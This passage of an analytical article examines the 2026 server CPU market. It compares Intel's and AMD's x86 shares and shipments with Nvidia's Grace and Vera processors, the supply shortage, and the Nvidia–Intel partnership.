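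Intel counts the embedded CPUs it sells for networking and storage equipment as data-centre products, but AMD does not, which makes Intel's lead over AMD look much larger than it is. *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026) reports Mercury's second-quarter figures, in which AMD had 34.5% by the usual method and 46.4% without this difference in accounting.

Jon Peddie Research counts units as well. It reports 8.13 million server CPUs for the third quarter in *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined -3.4% sequentially and -6.5% year over year* (2026). The phrase "server CPU" could include Arm chips, but the numbers indicate that it does not. AMD's share of 34.1% and Intel's of 65.9% add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for Nvidia or Amazon. The firm also counted 60.8 million PC processors:

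60.8 million + 8.13 million = 68.93 million

That is exactly the total for x86 CPUs in Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*.

The table combines Mercury's shares with Jon Peddie Research's unit counts. The shares for the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are calculated from the changes Martin reports.

| Quarter | AMD's share of x86 server CPUs | Intel's share | x86 server CPUs shipped |
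| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q2 2025 | 27.2% | 72.8% | – |
| Q3 2025 | – | – | 6.59 million |
| Q1 2026 | 33.2% | 66.8% | – |
| Q2 2026 | 34.5% | 65.5% | 7.83 million |
| Q3 2026 | 35.5% | 64.5% | 8.13 million |

IDC, the third firm, measures revenue instead of units. In June 2026 it found that Arm servers took more than 45% of server revenue, according to *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue* (Shilov, 2026). This figure does include Nvidia, but it counts the full price of each machine. When Nvidia sells a rack with 36 Grace chips and 72 GPUs, the whole sale counts as Arm revenue, even though most of the money pays for the GPUs.

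A small example shows how much difference this makes. Colette Kress's figures imply that Vera Rubin systems bring in about $227,000 for each Vera they contain. Suppose customers buy 100 ordinary x86 servers at $20,000 each and eight units of Vera Rubin hardware at $227,000 each:

- x86: 100 × $20,000 = $2.0 million
- Arm: 8 × $227,000 = $1.8 million

Arm has 48% of the revenue but only 7% of the machines. At $5,000 each, the eight Vera chips cost $40,000, or about 1% of what the customers spent. IDC's finding is good evidence that Nvidia's GPU systems sell very well, but it does not mean that Arm chips do nearly half the work that x86 servers used to do.

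### Nvidia's chips beside the x86 market

Nvidia shipped nearly 2.5 million Grace CPUs between the chip's launch and the end of May 2026. Intel and AMD ship that many server CPUs in four weeks at the third quarter's rate.

Nvidia's recent sales are a better guide than its total since launch, and there are two rough ways to estimate them. Grace brought in more than $5 billion in the 12 months before late August. At $5,000 each, the leaked price for Vera, that would be about a million chips, or 250,000 a quarter. At the other extreme, Mercury's president, Dean McCarron, thought in May that Nvidia could ship about 4 million CPUs in its financial year, or a million a quarter. As a share of all the server CPUs from Intel, AMD and Nvidia:

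- Low estimate: 0.25 ÷ (8.13 + 0.25) = 3%
- High estimate: 1 ÷ (8.13 + 1) = 11%

The low estimate is probably too low, because Grace is older than Vera and may well cost less. The high estimate looks too high compared with Nvidia's own shipment total. Most of the chips in either estimate are used alongside GPUs.

Nvidia's numbers are even smaller for servers without GPUs. It had probably shipped between 200,000 and about a million standalone Grace chips by July, while Intel and AMD ship roughly 30 million server CPUs a year. Even if Nvidia had shipped a million in a single year, that would have been only about 3% of the three companies' total.

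Nvidia has probably taken more business from Intel and AMD as a supplier of host CPUs. Before Grace, Nvidia's GPU servers needed x86 host CPUs, commonly two for every eight GPUs. At that ratio, 72 GPUs would need 18 x86 chips. One of Nvidia's racks uses 36 Grace chips for 72 GPUs, so each Grace chip replaces about half an x86 chip. If 1.5 to 2.3 million Grace chips went into GPU systems, Intel and AMD lost sales of roughly 750,000 to 1.15 million processors over about three years.

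Growth has more than made up for that loss. Intel and AMD shipped 1.54 million more server CPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. That increase is larger than the highest plausible number of standalone Grace chips Nvidia had ever shipped.

But x86 server CPU shipments can reach a record while x86's share falls. If all Arm suppliers together had shipped 1.5 million server CPUs in the third quarter of 2025 and 3 million a year later, x86's share of all server CPUs would have fallen from 81% to 73%. These Arm figures are invented. Neither Amazon nor Nvidia publishes quarterly shipments, so nobody outside the companies can tell how fast x86's share is changing.

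### Intel's and AMD's results, and the shortage

In January 2026, Intel gave a weak forecast for the first quarter and admitted that it had not been ready for the new demand, according to Oninvest's *'Intel killer'*. It was short of products, and its new manufacturing process was producing too many defective chips. The Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon told Yahoo Finance, in an article reproduced in Nenni's *Nvidia is moving in on Intel and AMD's home turf*, that Intel has its own factories and should have been in a good position. But he said it had been selling equipment "for pennies on the dollar" only two quarters earlier.

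By the second quarter, Intel's data-centre revenue was 59% higher than a year before, a record rate of growth. It still lost share to AMD, because AMD's shipments grew faster. Martin reports that the two companies' combined server shipments rose by nearly 20%. Together with the change in shares, that gives each company's growth in units:

- AMD: 1.20 × 34.5 ÷ 27.2 = 1.52
- Intel: 1.20 × 65.5 ÷ 72.8 = 1.08

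AMD therefore shipped about 50% more server CPUs than a year before, and Intel only about 8% more. Since Intel's data-centre revenue grew by 59%, its revenue per chip must have risen a lot:

1.59 ÷ 1.08 = 1.47

This is only an estimate, because Intel's Data Center Group may sell other products as well as CPUs. But with an increase of almost half, Intel probably raised prices, sold more of its expensive many-core processors, or both. Jon Peddie Research says that demand from AI agents supported a "higher-value product mix" in the third quarter.

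So Intel's record came mostly from charging more per chip rather than shipping many more chips, as one would expect in a shortage. Higher x86 prices help Nvidia a little because they make Vera's price easier to accept.

In January, Jordan Klein of the bank Mizuho said AMD was in a better position to meet demand because TSMC makes its chips, and that hyperscalers were now choosing its server processors over Intel's, according to Oninvest. In February, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called the CPU market "absolutely on fire", as IBTimes UK's *Meta Inks $100B Chip Deal With AMD* reports. But by November AMD also acknowledged that it could not meet demand, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Intel 5,1 százalékpontot nyert az asztali processzorok piacán* (2026). The site adds that AMD would probably overtake Intel in total revenue by the end of the year, though that total includes GPUs. Martin cites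 a report that Su thought AMD's Instinct GPUs could bring in more than $30 billion in 2027.

The x86 market kept growing in the third quarter. Server units rose 20% from a year earlier according to Tom's Hardware, or 23% by Jon Peddie Research's counts, but only 4% from the second quarter. Demand still exceeded supply, so the number of chips Intel and AMD could make probably limited the growth.

The cause of the shortage also changed during the year. At first, Intel could not make enough silicon. By the end of October, Burke was writing that a shortage of substrates had moved the bottleneck "into the package". A substrate is the small board that connects a silicon die to the rest of the server, and a finished die cannot be used without one.

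A weak PC market may ease the shortage of server processors somewhat. Intel had already moved production from PC chips to server chips, and Intel and AMD indicated in their results that PC processor shipments would fall by more than 20% in the fourth quarter, according to Lilly. Intel could use some of the spare capacity for Xeons if the same factory lines can make them and it can get enough substrates. That would remove one of the best reasons to try a new supplier like Nvidia.

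### The case that Nvidia takes business from Intel and AMD

By value, Nvidia already sells most of what goes into an AI data centre. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Yahoo Finance, in the article Nenni reproduces, that Nvidia added networking when it bought Mellanox in 2020 and that adding CPUs was a sensible next step. A customer that already buys Nvidia's GPUs and switches can order CPUs from Nvidia too and ask it to make everything work together.

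Nvidia also has a defensive reason to sell CPUs. Customers who can't get enough processors to run their agents' code may delay their GPU orders. Luria thought Nvidia was offering its own CPUs to help keep its sales going. A GPU system brings in far more money than a standalone CPU, so Nvidia could accept a modest profit on Vera, or even none, to avoid such delays. Intel can't give up CPU profit in this way, because server CPUs are the main thing it sells to data centres. AMD can, but it has a smaller GPU business to protect.

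Burke argues that the fast link between Vera and Nvidia's GPUs helps Nvidia sell host CPUs, because ordinary x86 processors can't match it without custom integration. The link may also help when a company that prefers uniform hardware, as Meta does, wants the same processor beside its GPUs and in its other servers.

For standalone servers, Nvidia relies more on the speed of each Vera core, which shortens the steps that an agent has to run one after another. Burke thinks customers will pay high prices for CPUs because a slow launch of their agents would cost them more than the chips.

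Richard Windsor, an independent analyst, made the boldest forecast, calling the Meta deal an "Intel killer". According to Oninvest's summary of a MarketWatch report, Windsor argued that Arm server chips had often failed because they could not run the older software in data centres, and that Meta's decision suggested this problem was largely in the past. He also argued that because power was scarce, buyers would care most about performance per watt, where he thought Arm had the advantage. He expected more deals for Arm processors within months.

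He was right about the deals, as Meta made CPU deals with Arm and Amazon within ten weeks of the Nvidia announcement. But he was too quick to generalise from Meta, because many smaller companies can't recompile their software as Meta can. His point about efficiency is also too broad, because AMD's x86 chips matched or beat Grace in some performance-per-watt tests. And in the quarter after his forecast, Intel's data-centre business grew faster than ever before.

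The best evidence for this side is that other large customers followed Meta. In February, Burke wrote that investors should watch whether companies such as Oracle would deploy Nvidia's CPUs without GPUs, and whether cloud customers could rent them. By October, Oracle was renting out standalone Vera. Nvidia was then competing with the cloud companies' own CPUs while selling those companies GPUs, as Burke had predicted.

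### The case that Intel and AMD have more to fear from others

Intel and AMD were selling every server processor they could make, so a Vera processor sold to Oracle or Meta did not necessarily take a sale from either company, because they may have had no chip to offer. If supply caught up, each Vera order would be more likely to replace an order for x86 chips.

Existing software also protects x86 outside the largest companies. This protection will weaken as Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Arm persuade software makers to support Arm's instruction set as well as x86, but Nvidia gets no exclusive advantage because each of these companies benefits from the others' efforts.

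The cloud companies' own Arm CPUs are a bigger competitor to Intel and AMD than Nvidia is, at least for now. The Decoder points out that Meta's purchase of standalone CPUs from Nvidia was unusual. Graviton supplied more than half of Amazon's new CPU capacity for three years in a row, and each of those chips went into a server that might otherwise have used a Xeon or an EPYC. Amazon's contract with Meta alone covers at least 20 million cores, equivalent to about 104,000 Graviton5 chips. That is half the lowest estimate for all the standalone Grace chips Nvidia had shipped.

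The cloud companies also avoid paying another supplier's profit margin, so they are likely to keep using their own chips. A company that has spent years developing its own processor is less likely to return to x86 than a customer that is unhappy with Vera.

Even so, companies that design their own Arm CPUs can still want x86 processors. Intel said it had signed 10 long-term supply agreements for CPUs, and Martin reports that Google was among the customers. Google has its own Arm processor, Axion, and had already ported about 30,000 software packages to Arm, but it still wanted a guaranteed supply of Intel's chips. Its cloud customers may need x86, and Google may not be able to get enough Axion chips to replace its x86 processors.

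The evidence from 2026 mostly favours this second case. Intel's revenue and AMD's shipments both grew strongly in the year Nvidia made its first big push into standalone CPUs. But Nvidia did not ship Vera in large numbers until about August, and the shortage would have hidden some of Vera's effect. The results for 2026 are therefore a better test of Grace than of Vera.

The Yahoo Finance article that Nenni reproduces attributes the growing demand for CPUs partly to small AI models, which can run without a GPU. If running these models on CPUs becomes common, Vera should benefit, because generating text needs a lot of memory bandwidth. Databases and web pages depend less on bandwidth, so AMD's and Intel's higher core counts may matter more for them.

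### How AMD and Intel responded

AMD's main competing processor is Venice, which runs existing x86 software. AMD can offer the 256-core version to customers that want the most agents per server, and a version with 64 or 96 faster cores to customers that want each agent to finish quickly. Nvidia offers Vera only with 88 cores.

AMD also copied Nvidia's practice of selling complete systems. Meta's orders for AMD's Helios racks include Venice CPUs, just as its orders for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems include Vera CPUs. Competition between Nvidia and AMD in host CPUs may depend more on whose GPUs a customer chooses than on the CPUs themselves.

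Intel has no comparable GPU business and has concentrated on supply. Long-term agreements make customers more certain of getting their processors and let Intel plan its factories around expected orders. A customer is also less likely to choose Vera in place of Xeons it has already promised to buy. Intel has also been paying more attention to smaller sellers. An executive at a company that builds systems with Intel and AMD chips told Martin that Intel had become more active after a period when AMD was getting more of his attention.

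In February, Burke thought Intel might respond by using its factories to offer Arm-based alternatives, or by making Xeon more distinctive. Intel has done more of the second, with Nvidia's help.

### Nvidia's work with Intel

Nvidia and Intel have been partners as well as competitors since September 2025, five months before the Meta deal. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and Intel's shares jumped 30% (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Intel shares surge 30% as Nvidia announces $5 billion investment*). Under the agreement, Intel is to design x86 server processors for Nvidia that connect to Nvidia's GPUs through NVLink.

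A Xeon with NVLink could send data to a GPU much faster than one that relies on PCIe, if its memory is fast enough. Burke's argument that x86 can't match Vera without custom integration would then no longer apply to Intel, because these chips have that integration.

In the meantime, customers can already combine Rubin GPUs with Intel's current Xeon 6 processors, as Oracle plans to do in some of its systems. This lets a company keep x86 software on the host while using Nvidia's newest GPUs, and it frees Vera chips for other uses. If a customer used Xeon hosts for 100,000 Rubin GPUs, Nvidia would need 50,000 fewer Vera CPUs, enough to fill about 195 of its standalone CPU racks.

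The arrangement makes sense for Nvidia because it earns most of its money from GPUs. Some customers would never accept an Arm host, and Nvidia would rather sell them GPUs with a Xeon than lose them to AMD. Intel gets back some of the host business it lost to Grace. AMD has the most to lose because it wants those customers to buy its CPUs and GPUs together.

Nvidia also gains when Intel's shares rise. Its stake in Intel was worth roughly $7.9 billion at the end of 2025, or 61% of its holdings in listed companies, according to Fintool's *Nvidia's $13B Portfolio Shakeup* (2026). The filing behind those figures also showed that Nvidia had sold all its shares in Arm. Fintool's headline goes too far in calling the change a bet on x86, because Nvidia does not need to own part of Arm to use its instruction set, and a month after the filing it launched Vera, with Arm-compatible cores of its own design.

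Intel and Nvidia still compete for GPU-free servers like Meta's, where a fast link to a GPU is no use and buyers have to choose between a Xeon and an Nvidia CPU.
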